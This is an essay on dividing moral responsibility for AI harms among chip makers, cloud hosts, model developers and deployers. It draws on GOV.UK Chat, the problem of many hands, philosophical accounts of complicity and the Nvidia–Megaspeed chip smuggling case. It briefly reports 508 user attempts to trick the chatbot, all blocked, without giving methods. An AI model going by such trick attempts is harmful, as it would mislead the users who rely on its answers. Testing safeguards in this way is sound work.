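# Dividing moral responsibility for harmful AI use among chip makers, cloud hosts, model developers and deployers

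## The companies behind an AI deployment and the problem of many hands

When somebody does harm with an AI system that several companies helped to supply, dividing moral responsibility means deciding who should answer for the harm, and for how much of it. This report discusses four kinds of organisation. A *chip maker* designs or sells the processors that train and run AI systems. A *cloud host* rents out computing power, storage or ready-made software tools from its data centres. A *model developer* trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. A *deployer*, which may be a business, a ministry or a police force, uses an AI system or offers it to users. Chip makers and cloud hosts together are called *infrastructure providers*, and any company that provides something the deployer's system depends on is a *supplier*.

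Philosophical work on complicity and on the problem of many hands bears on how to divide responsibility among these companies. Complicity is the wrong of helping somebody else to do wrong. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many parties contributed to an outcome. Applying either one requires knowing clearly who supplies what.

### One service, from chip to user

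GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the British government's mobile app. It uses the government's published guidance to answer questions about taxes, benefits and other public services. The deployer is the Government Digital Service (GDS), a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The app had 563,000 registered users when GDS opened the chatbot to them in May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The service is fairly harmless, and GDS has published enough about it for an outsider to trace most of the organisations behind it.

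Chips are the bottom layer of the deployment. GDS reaches its language model through Bedrock, which Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses to sell access to AI models. Amazon (2026) reported that Bedrock runs most of its inference, the computing that turns a question into an answer, on Trainium, a chip Amazon designed. Nvidia processors work alongside it, according to GuruFocus' *Amazon Says Bedrock Now Mostly Runs On Trainium*. A question about childcare therefore probably runs on an Amazon chip, or possibly on an Nvidia one, and GDS doesn't need to know which. Nvidia's customer here is Amazon, so once the processor is in Amazon's data centre, Nvidia doesn't need to deal with GDS.

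The cloud host plays a larger part, which continues after the sale. In the test version that DSIT described in October 2025, AWS hosted the chatbot's program, a database that keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and a search index of the guidance. AWS also supplied Titan, a small Amazon model that turns text into numbers so that the search can find passages close in meaning to the question. AWS provides these services each time someone asks a question.

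Anthropic, the model developer, trained Claude, which writes the answers. The Government Digital Service (GDS) does not train it further. Anthropic did more than supply the model, because its staff also discussed the proposed approach with GDS and gave engineering support. But according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, the model is hosted in AWS accounts that GDS controls, and Anthropic has no access to the questions or the answers.

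GDS does the rest. It wrote the program and chose which guidance the chatbot may draw on. It also filters out pages likely to contain personal data and runs checks on each answer before the user sees it. During two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an improper answer, and *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped every one. In *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), GDS warns users that the tool can make mistakes and advises them to check the pages it links to.

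Amazon is a chip maker, a cloud host and, through Titan, a model developer. It is also an investor in Anthropic and has announced a further $5 billion investment. Anthropic has committed to run its models on Amazon's Trainium chips for the next decade and names AWS as its primary training and cloud provider. Cloud hosts and model developers are not paired exclusively, though. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and data-centre business, notes that AWS has recently gained OpenAI's models and Microsoft has gained Claude, while Google sells both Claude and its own Gemini. Because one company can fill several roles, a judgement about its responsibility has to cover every role it played. Amazon, for example, could hardly excuse itself as a host by blaming the chip maker if it had also made the chips.

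### What a cloud host sells

How much a host contributes to a harmful use depends on which product the customer bought. Three kinds matter most.

| Product | What the host supplies | What the customer must still do | Example in GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service | Raw computing power, storage and networking | Choose, install and run all the software | The rented capacity under GDS's own program |
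| Platform as a service | Working tools, such as databases, transcription, translation or face recognition | Connect the tools and feed them data | The managed database and search index |
| Access to a hosted model | Output from a general-purpose AI model that runs in the host's data centre | Write the instructions and build a product around the model | Claude on Bedrock |

If a three-person firm wants to monitor thousands of telephone calls and rents bare servers, it has to find or build speech recognition, which may be beyond its ability. If it buys transcription as a platform service instead, the host provides the speech recognition, and the firm can start operating within weeks. The host has then supplied much of the firm's ability to eavesdrop, and can tell from the service it sold what sort of thing the firm is doing.

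Access to a hosted model is often classed as a platform service too. It deserves its own row because a second company, the developer, frequently stands behind the tool, and because the tool has no fixed function. Claude can explain a childcare rule, and it can also sort informers' letters. The supplier's contribution may be very large while the sale reveals almost nothing about the purpose. (A company that sells a finished application over the internet, such as webmail, provides software as a service, and it is closer to a deployer than to a host.)

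### Senses of responsibility

If GOV.UK Chat gave a claimant the wrong deadline for a benefit and she lost £600, the question "Who is responsible?" could mean four things: whose acts caused the loss, who deserves blame for it, who owes her the money, or who has a duty to stop it happening again.

The party that causes a harm may not be the one to blame for it or the one that must pay for it. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a paper on how people judge causes, discusses a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. The marksmen caused his death, but the law did not hold them responsible for it because they had fired in reasonable defence of themselves or others. Compensation can also be separate from blame, as when an employer pays for a careless employee's mistake. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that people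 often confuse responsibility with liability, and that attention to who must pay crowds out the other senses of responsibility. The temptation to confuse the two is strong in an AI supply chain, where the company best able to pay may be several steps away from the harm.

Blame for past harm can depend on what duties someone had beforehand. Most philosophers hold that someone is blameworthy only if they did something wrong, and *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility in synthetic biology, points out that this wrong may be the neglect of a forward-looking responsibility, a duty about what to do in future. If AWS never had a duty to check what a customer was doing, it isn't blameworthy for failing to check. Much of any dispute about blaming a host is therefore about what the host had a duty to do.

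Blame has further conditions. On the standard view, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions are a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

A party is usually said to contribute to an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without its act. This test is easy to pass, perhaps too easy, since there would have been no wrong deadline without the chip or without the electricity. Thompson therefore treats the test as a threshold. A party that passes it is one causal factor among many and may still bear little of the responsibility.

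The same test can also excuse parties too easily. If hosts A and B are both willing to serve a blackmailer and A gets the contract, A can argue that its supply made no difference because B would have stepped in. But B could have said the same about A, and if the excuse works for each of them, nobody is responsible. Thompson's solution is to count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. Without B, the blackmailer would have needed A, so A contributed. That doesn't show that A's refusal would have spared the victim any harm, which may still matter to what A ought to have done.

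On Thompson's account of the knowledge condition, ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can meet the condition without having foreseen a subordinate's specific blunder, if the executive should have known that blunders of that kind were probable. Similarly, a cloud host might be at fault without knowing that a particular customer would commit fraud, if fraud was a likely use of what it sold and it took no precautions.

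Officials who say they were not free to act otherwise usually mean that they disliked their options. In Thompson's example from the oil industry, regulators may have had to permit deep-water drilling, but they had the authority to require the companies to spend more on safety. Similarly, a supplier under commercial pressure can often attach conditions to a sale it feels it cannot refuse. Because knowledge and freedom both come in degrees, they are more useful than causation for distinguishing one supplier's blame from another's.

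### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to a government policy, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. He rejected the two usual solutions, which are to hold responsible whoever stands highest in the chain of authority, or to hold responsible the whole body or all its members alike. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each official personally by the criteria of cause, knowledge and freedom, and testing every excuse on its merits.

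Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that a leader who ceremonially "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and that the search for those at fault often ends there. He also argues that holding only the organisation responsible makes all its members equally blameworthy or equally excused, whatever each of them did. He objects to stopping at fines or condemnation of the organisation, not to using them.

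Unlike a ministry, an AI supply chain has nobody in charge of the whole. Contracts link neighbours in the chain, but GDS cannot give orders to Nvidia, nor can AWS give orders to Anthropic. Here, the hierarchical answer would hold the deployer, or the richest company, responsible for everything, and the collective answer would blame "the AI industry". Thompson's objections apply to both, and so does his remedy, with companies in the place of officials. But each company, unlike an official, is made up of many people. The salesperson who knows what the customer wants may never speak to the engineer who knows what the product can do.

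The case of the claimant with the wrong deadline shows how many parties can contribute to one error. Another department may have published a faulty page, Titan may have retrieved the wrong passage, Claude may have misread the right one, or the automatic check on the answer may have let the error through. The claimant also could have followed the link but did not. Each party can blame someone else, and more than one of them may be right to do so.

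The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument and extends it to machine learning. Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels: companies in which no one person is responsible for all development decisions, separate groups of engineers who write separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may itself be at fault. She named three other barriers to accountability. Developers excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs". People blame the computer, which is like blaming the bullet in a shooting. Software companies keep ownership rights but disclaim liability in their terms of service.

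These worries had a real example in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that injured and killed patients at several hospitals in the 1980s. According to *Therac-25*, a university teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, the American regulator afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

Machine learning makes the problem worse because companies build on general-purpose models that other companies trained, so many people have already shaped a component before the deployer uses it. When such a model fails in a narrow use, Cooper and colleagues note, it is hard to separate the developer's duty to state the limits of proper use from the deployer's duty to stay within them. They still regard tracing the harm as a solvable technical problem. That seems right for an error like the wrong deadline, where logs exist, though nobody can tell from a log whose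 duty it was to prevent the error.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same split in terms of knowledge. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and the firm that finally uses the system may never learn of those weaknesses. They would keep that firm primarily responsible and add others according to contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, which are sensible criteria. Microsoft, a large cloud host, funded the project. The paper's chain begins with the developer, so it leaves out the chip maker.

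Thompson concedes that his method has a limit. Even after everyone has received their due blame, the harm may exceed the sum of the individual faults. In the extreme case, called a responsibility void, none of the parties can be held responsible for the harmful outcome.

### Complicity, and what there is to apportion

Nobody meant the claimant any harm. The case is different if a secret police force uses the same kind of rented servers and hosted model to draw up lists of dissidents to arrest. The police are then the *principal wrongdoer*, the body that commits the wrong, and the question is whether the suppliers are guilty of *complicity*, meaning culpable contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The definition requires culpability because even the company that supplies the building's electricity contributes. Philosophers disagree about whether a contribution is culpable because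 of the contributor's intention, the contributor's knowledge or the difference the contribution makes.

Apportioning responsibility among these parties could mean three different things. The most modest is ranking them. Thompson (2004) says in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without this implying that degrees of fault correspond to proportionate shares of compensation. A ranking may be all that a critic or journalist needs.

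Dividing responsibility into shares takes more than ranking the parties by blame. Suppose a victim is owed £100,000 and everyone agrees that the deployer is most to blame, followed by the developer, the host and the chip maker. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent fit that ranking, but so do shares of 97, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 per cent. The host would pay £20,000 under the first division and £1,000 under the second, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either. Although the payments must add up to the sum owed, blame has no fixed total, since two people who together push a car over a cliff may each deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone.

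In the third sense, dividing responsibility means assigning tasks. For example, one company verifies customers, another tests the model, and another watches for misuse. Two companies can each be fully responsible for the same task. Thompson's later proposals take this approach. He would have an inquiry find out who did what, and then name particular people to oversee the defective arrangements in future. He admits that this involves more people, but if the failure recurs, it will be clear whose job it was to prevent it.

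## Finding out what each supplier knew and could see

To rank suppliers by blame, divide a debt among them or assign them tasks, we need to know what each supplier did and what its staff knew at the time. On 3 December 2026 the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of the company's chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

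For each supplier, an investigator should record what it supplied, when, on what terms, how much help its staff gave, what warnings it received and who could have stopped the supply. Most of this will be in orders, contracts, support requests and internal messages. The terms matter because a contract may have given the supplier a right to inspect or suspend that it never used. Staff help matters because engineers who spend weeks fitting a service to a customer's needs usually learn what those needs are.

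A supplier's responsibility depends heavily on when it could have learned of the misuse. Suppose a chip maker ships processors to a customer in January, and a cloud host rents servers to the same customer from January to December. At the end of March, a newspaper reports that the customer is a blackmailer. The chip maker did not know this when it shipped the processors, and it may have little left to withhold except repairs and software updates. The host can also plead ignorance for the first three months, but not for the nine months it kept serving the customer after the report.

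The record should also name the people each warning reached. If a customer tells a salesperson something alarming and the salesperson tells nobody, the executive who renews the contract may not know about it. The company may still be at fault for having no way to pass such news to someone with the authority to act on it.

### What each layer can see

What a supplier learns in the normal course of business depends on its place in the chain. The table shows what each supplier usually learns, though a contract or a particular product can change this.

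| Layer | What it normally sees | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Orders, the resellers and server makers that buy its chips, delivery addresses, requests for support | Who holds a chip after resale, and what runs on it |
| Cloud host | The account holder, billing, the region of the data centre, the services in use, the volume of storage | The content of the customer's files, and what the customer does with the results |
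| Model developer | Prompts (the instructions users give the model) and outputs, if it runs the model itself | What the customer does with an output; almost everything, if the model runs on somebody else's servers |
| Deployer | The purpose, the users, the data and the complaints | How the developer trained the model, and any weaknesses that suppliers have not disclosed |

A host that says it cannot see what a customer is doing may mean several things. It may be unable to read a file because only the customer has the key. It may be able to read the file but have promised not to. Or it may keep a log that nobody on its staff opens, which is a much weaker excuse than not having the key.

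A supplier can also learn a lot without reading any content. If each person at the three-person firm that buys transcription as a platform service spent 160 hours a month on the telephone, the firm would produce at most 480 hours of calls. If the host bills it for 20,000 hours in a month, the recordings are mostly of other people. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a contract to transcribe a broadcaster's archive, so the host has reason to ask about the recordings but not yet to accuse anyone.

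Reed and colleagues report that *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) describes these chains as interdependent organisations linked by flows of data. *AI in your supply chain*, a summary of research on such chains by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that each company keeps control of its own system while the data passes through many companies. On this description, the chip maker's processors handle all the data but the company receives none of it, so the evidence about what it knew has to come from its sales.

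Reed and colleagues point out that a fault may arise only when two companies' components interact, in which case neither company could have found it by examining its own product. In other cases, one company knows about a risk but does not share that knowledge, most likely, they think, because of commercial confidentiality.

Outsiders can reconstruct part of the network from public documents. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model developers, ran automated searches for news and company announcements, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. Their data run to October 2026 and cover over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. The map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large developers, so an obscure chip reseller could easily be missing. It can show that a host and a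 deployer did business, but finding out whether the host's staff understood what the deployer was doing still requires the host's own records.

### How modular work keeps people from knowing

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about which harms they thought they could or should address. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers, and seven contributors to open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

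Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody needs to understand the inside of anyone else's part. Large systems would be hard to build without it, but engineers who are used to ignoring everything outside their own part can come to ignore the people the product affects as well. One participant compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." A machine-translation engineer left bias to whichever client deployed the service. The technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

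Other participants blamed scale. One, who worked on a machine-learning framework, knew all its current clients and was confident that none did harm, but expected to lose track once there were 10,000. A company with that many clients would struggle to track them all equally closely, but it could still examine the 50 whose orders seem strange.

Several participants had found out about uses with fairly little effort. One client asked an engineer's team for "object tracking". The engineer watched the client's videos and saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. The client wanted to monitor them, including their breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Another company let people download its software either openly or by supplying an email address, and a participant preferred the sign-ups because the company then knew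 who its users were.

Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, particularly as Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts and other participants. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT appeared. They are better evidence of how ignorance comes about. In most of these cases, people were ignorant because the division of work gave nobody the job of asking, not because anyone had decided to be. One participant said his working week included no time for thinking about responsible AI. That may be a reasonable excuse for him, but not for his employer, which decided how he would spend the week.

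*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole supply chains. Companies often join a chain with little documentation of whom they depend on or who depends on them. Hopkins and colleagues think this lack of planning has encouraged an assumption of minimal responsibility, which suits the more powerful companies. They add that different sources can lead to the same output, so an investigator may be unable to trace an output back to the model or data behind it. But they argue that people built these chains and could design them to take account of such risks. If so, a supplier that could have required better records but chose not to has a weaker excuse when those records are missing.

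### When ignorance is an excuse

Thompson's rule that deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse suggests a three-part test for suppliers. A supplier's ignorance is wilful, and culpable, if the supplier knew of the risk, could easily have asked and chose not to.

A supplier knows of the risk if it knows that customers of this kind, or buyers of this product, fairly often do harm with it, even if it doesn't suspect a particular customer. A company that has never thought about an obvious risk is careless rather than wilfully ignorant, and may deserve blame for its carelessness.

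The law sometimes treats wilful ignorance as knowledge. The US Export Administration Regulations, which govern sales of advanced chips abroad, define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials may infer that awareness when a person wilfully avoids the facts.

Whether checking customers is worth the money depends on how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a cloud host has 400 customers for bulk transcription of telephone calls, and knows from past cases that about 1 in 100 such customers eavesdrops illegally. Each check costs £200, and the checks expose half of the offenders. Checking all 400 customers therefore costs £80,000 and should expose two of the four offenders. If each would otherwise do £500,000 of harm, the checks prevent about £1 million of harm. Among 400 customers for ordinary file storage, where perhaps 1 in 100,000 is an offender,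 the same spending would prevent about £1,000 of harm. Money is a crude measure of what eavesdropping does to people, but the gap is large enough that the host could reasonably question its transcription customers and not its storage customers.

If a supplier asked sensible questions and the customer gave plausible but false answers, the supplier has a good excuse. A supplier that never asked can't claim the same excuse by arguing that the customer would have lied anyway. It may be true that asking would have made no difference to the victims, but the supplier had no way of knowing that when it decided not to ask.

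A supplier can also have good reasons not to read what its customers write or store. Anthropic has no access to the questions people put to GOV.UK Chat, which protects those people, and a host that read all its customers' files to find the few criminals would wrong the rest. A supplier that doesn't read content should be judged by whether it uses the other checks available to it. It can verify the customer's identity, ask about the purpose and examine its own business records, as Microsoft did when it investigated a military customer without reading the customer's data.

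One objection to blaming suppliers for what they know is that it punishes companies for investigating their customers. Suppose host A reviews its riskiest customers and discovers a blackmailer, while host B reviews nobody. If blame depended only on actual knowledge, A could be blamed but B could not, and A's directors might sensibly decide to stop reviewing. Judging B by what a reasonable review would have found removes most of B's advantage from not looking. A has done nothing wrong by discovering the blackmailer and is to blame only if it keeps serving him.

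The objection still has some force in practice. A's review produces documents that a critic or a court can quote, whereas anyone who wants to blame B has to guess what B would have found. A host that searches unusually hard will also discover customers whom no reasonable review would have caught, and dropping them will cost it revenue that its rivals keep. It therefore seems right to give A credit for searching if it acts on what it finds, and not to treat B's lack of records as a sign of innocence. A minimum standard of checking for every host would help more, because B could no longer gain by having no records.

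### Nvidia and smuggled chips

US export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Much of the argument about smuggling concerns Megaspeed, a cloud host based in Singapore. It spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). American officials have been investigating whether it sent chips into China, rather than only renting them to Chinese customers over the internet. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

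In May 2025 Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and noted that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a backpack. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) also quotes him as saying that customers "monitor themselves very carefully". These remarks are not very reassuring, because smugglers can use shipping containers and self-monitoring is least reliable among customers who intend to cheat.

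Huang had also received a warning by then. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that, by his account, he first learned of the government's investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026) notes that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Although an investigation isn't proof, and "no evidence" may have meant no proof, a supplier has clear reason to ask more questions when a customer is under investigation for smuggling and reluctant to let the supplier inspect its chips.

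Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, without having received the formal government letter that requires a licence for sales to a named customer. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reports that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed for suspicious activity although it had found no evidence of diversion. A careful supplier should refuse a customer it finds suspicious, and treating that refusal as an admission of guilt punishes Nvidia for checking its customers.

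Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that in October 2025 he ordered the block on sales to Megaspeed, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). If so, Nvidia may have kept selling for four months longer than it says. Teter also indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block, in which case Megaspeed could have kept buying from them. He said that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 advanced chips as a sign of smuggling. The committee's Republican majority wrote this summary and chose which points to include.

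Huang gave his own interview to House members on 1 December 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks the company had made or why it had stopped selling. He said that Teter was responsible for such checks. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) quotes the committee chairman in its headline. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang that she could not tell whether it was wilful blindness or "just plain incompetence".

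Huang's answers don't distinguish between the two, and a busy executive who had properly delegated the work could also have given them. But delegation is a poor defence of his public assurances. As late as October 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says Ties to Company in Spy Probe* (2026) reported him as saying that Nvidia had checked that Megaspeed did not illegally send chips to China. Someone who gives that assurance should know what the checks were. His personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive is another reason to give his confidence in the firm little weight.

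At the Senate hearing two days after the interview, Huang said with regret that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

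Nvidia may well have complied with the rules, but it could still be to blame. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". A company could meet that standard by deliberately avoiding forming any belief about its customers. The moral question is what Nvidia would have believed if it had made the inquiries that its warnings called for.

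Huang's admission changes what Nvidia must do from now on. He has accepted that smuggling happens but hasn't said that any particular customer does it. This general belief doesn't oblige Nvidia to stop selling chips, but it satisfies the first part of the test for wilful ignorance, so Nvidia can no longer excuse a failure to ask by saying that it saw no risk. If a large buyer in the region refuses an inspection or can't account for its chips, Nvidia should withhold further sales until it gets an answer, and should tell its server makers to do the same. If it comes to believe that a particular buyer is smuggling, it should stop supplying that buyer. Nvidia should also correct its earlier statements, because two senators have asked whether Huang's denials influenced the government's decision to grant it export licences. It has taken reasonable first steps by creating the post of chief compliance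 officer and introducing Fleet Intelligence, software that helps detect smuggling.

Huang's admission in December 2026 is not evidence of what he believed in 2025, so we have to judge earlier sales on the warnings Nvidia had at the time. But Nvidia's responsibility began before its chief executive changed his mind. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, a server maker and Nvidia customer, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. From then on, at the latest, it was unreasonable to doubt that smuggling was a serious risk.

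Even a complete record of the smuggling would not show how the chips were used after they arrived. They may have been used to train weapons systems or shopping assistants. Huang told the House committee that he was not aware of any use of Nvidia chips by the Chinese military. To connect Nvidia with a particular harm, an investigator would have to trace the chips to the organisation that used them, then find out how much of that use Nvidia could have foreseen.

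## Deciding whether a supplier is complicit

Philosophers disagree about which facts make a supplier complicit, so knowing what it sold, knew and could have stopped doesn't settle the question. Three cases show how their tests differ. In each, a secret police force uses AI to list dissidents to arrest. A power company supplies electricity to police headquarters on the same terms as to every other building in the city, and everybody in the city knows what the police do there. A cloud host sells transcription to a three-person firm that is secretly a front for the police. It bills the firm for 20,000 hours of telephone calls a month without asking whose calls they are. An engineer at a model developer adapts a language model for the police so that it reads informers' letters and picks out the people most likely to be dissidents.

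### Intending to take part

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz tried to explain how people can be responsible for a harm when none of them individually made a difference to it. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved 8,000 airmen. The city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed at home, so each could tell the survivors that he had not caused their suffering. Kutz argues that each airman is nonetheless accountable for the raid because he intended to do his part in a joint project. An airman can intend this without being keen on the project.

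On this test the engineer is complicit, even if she works only for her salary, because she knows that adapting the model is her part in the police's project. The power company and the cloud host are not complicit. The power company does not have the project in mind when it supplies electricity, and nobody at the cloud host thinks of the transcription as police work.

The result for the power company seems right, but the host's case shows that the test is too narrow. Suppose a manager at the host discovers who is behind the firm, decides that customers' business is their own, and renews the contract. He intends to sell transcription and collect the fee. He has no wish to help find dissidents, and would be just as happy if the firm were transcribing something harmless. If complicity requires an intention to take part, suppliers can avoid it by taking no interest in what their customers do.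 Widder and Nafus found roughly this attitude among people who build AI systems.

A defender of Kutz might reply that the manager does intend to take part, because he knows the purpose of the contract he carries out. But the power company also knows the purpose of its contract. If carrying out a contract with that knowledge is enough to count as intending to take part, the test becomes a test of knowledge.

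### Contributing knowingly

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), put less weight on the contributor's aims. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their framework, a person is complicit if they made a causal or potentially causal contribution to someone else's wrong and knew or should have known about it. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame but isn't necessary. The manager who renews the contract is therefore complicit. The host that never asked is also complicit if 20,000 hours of calls should have prompted it to ask.

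A potential contribution is one that the wrong might have come to depend on. The summary's example is a back-up assassin who never fires because the first assassin succeeds. Similarly, a host might keep a spare copy of the police's system in case the main data centre fails. The police can count on that copy even if it never processes a letter.

Some relationships with a wrongdoer fall short of complicity. A chip maker's chief executive might dine with the chief of police and make excuses for him, while the company sells the force nothing. The executive may deserve criticism for his choice of friends, but he becomes complicit only if his support encourages the police to do more harm.

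At the other extreme, a helper may be a *co-principal*, who shares in planning and carrying out the wrong. The summary counts consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The engineer who adapts the language model might be one too. If she only follows a plan that the police and her employer made, she seems closer to an accomplice, though a serious one.

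Lepora and Goodin also use "complicity" more broadly than people who reserve the word for culpable contributions. On their account, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless. This difference matters little for suppliers, because hardly any of them sell under threat of violence.

The power company is a harder case for Lepora and Goodin's test. It contributes, since the police's computers need electricity, and it knows what the police do. Lepora and Goodin could say that it is complicit but deserves little blame, and their formula for grading blame allows for this. But it is doubtful that the company has done anything wrong. A city where the power company decides who has behaved well enough to get electricity would probably be worse than one where it serves everybody. It seems better to say that a company isn't culpable merely for supplying a necessity to everyone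 on equal terms.

A cloud host can rarely use this exception, because it chooses its customers, its terms usually allow it to suspend them, and it can close one account without cutting off the others. The power company would also lose the exception if it laid a special high-capacity line to the police's new data centre.

The test is also too broad if any kind of knowledge counts. A host with 100,000 customers may be sure that 50 of them are doing something terrible without knowing which. If that were enough, every large host would be complicit in such wrongs and could avoid complicity only by closing down. A host becomes complicit in a customer's wrong if it has good grounds to suspect that customer and keeps providing the service anyway, or if it skips reasonable checks that would have given it those grounds.

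### Whether a complicit party must help to cause the harm

The philosopher Björn Petersson argued in 2013 that Kutz had given up on causation too soon. Even if Dresden would have burned without a particular airman, he may still have helped to burn it. Some philosophers deny that a cause has to make a difference. Even if it does, the difference may be to how or when something happens. Without one of the bombers, the destruction would have followed a slightly different pattern. Similarly, even if another host would have served the police's front company, the host that did serve it affected when the lists were ready and which names were on them. Thompson's rule about the two hosts and the blackmailer leads to the same result for a different reason.

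Petersson is also unpersuaded by the argument that each contribution is tiny. A tiny contribution still counts, and a small fraction of an atrocity can itself be an atrocity. If a supplier's share in 8,000 wrongful arrests is one part in 8,000, the supplier has arguably done as much harm as someone who alone causes one wrongful arrest.

His point about overfishing applies well to supply chains. The trawler crews that emptied the cod grounds off Newfoundland had no joint project, and the stock would have collapsed even if any one of them had stayed in port. Kutz's test can't identify the people responsible, so we can do that only by asking who caught the fish. Chip makers, hosts and model developers often have no joint project either. If anything connects them to the arrests, it is that each supplied something the police used.

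The strongest case for Kutz is someone who intends to take part but fails. Petersson takes an example from a television sketch in which the mother of a blind young neo-Nazi secretly swaps his swastika badges for harmless ones. Suppose he marches in a demonstration that leads to violence, fully intending to do his part, but his cheerful badges calm people down. Petersson thinks we should blame him for trying but not for the violence.

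Brian Lawson, who defends Kutz, suggests that we care about results largely because they are evidence of what people intended. Petersson replies that blame is supposed to make people see what their choices led to, which it can't do if those choices led to nothing.

Now suppose that the engineer's model works so badly that the police never use it, and they find the dissidents with their old card index instead. Kutz would still hold her accountable for the arrests. On Lepora and Goodin's test she may be complicit too, since her work could have contributed. Petersson would blame her for what she tried to do. This seems the most accurate description, because she did something seriously wrong but did not help put the dissidents in prison.

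Petersson treats causal involvement as a minimum condition for complicity and doesn't claim to say which causes are culpable. The power company meets this condition, as do the people who mined the copper for its cables. But suppliers can fail to meet it, and that is a real possibility for chip makers. If smuggled processors went into a shopping assistant and the police used other processors, the company that made the smuggled ones had no part in the arrests, however careless it was about smuggling.

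### Tailoring as a test

Another approach is to ask whether the supplier adapted its product to the customer's purpose. Tailoring is a useful sign of complicity because it bears on every point the philosophers dispute. An engineer can hardly fit a model to a task without learning what the task is. She is also working on the customer's project as she does so, and the customer gets something it could not have bought off the shelf.

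| Test | Power company | Cloud host that never asked | Engineer who adapts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to take part (Kutz) | Not complicit | Not complicit | Complicit |
| Contribution it knew or should have known about (Lepora and Goodin) | Complicit, though perhaps barely to blame | Complicit | Complicit, or a co-principal |
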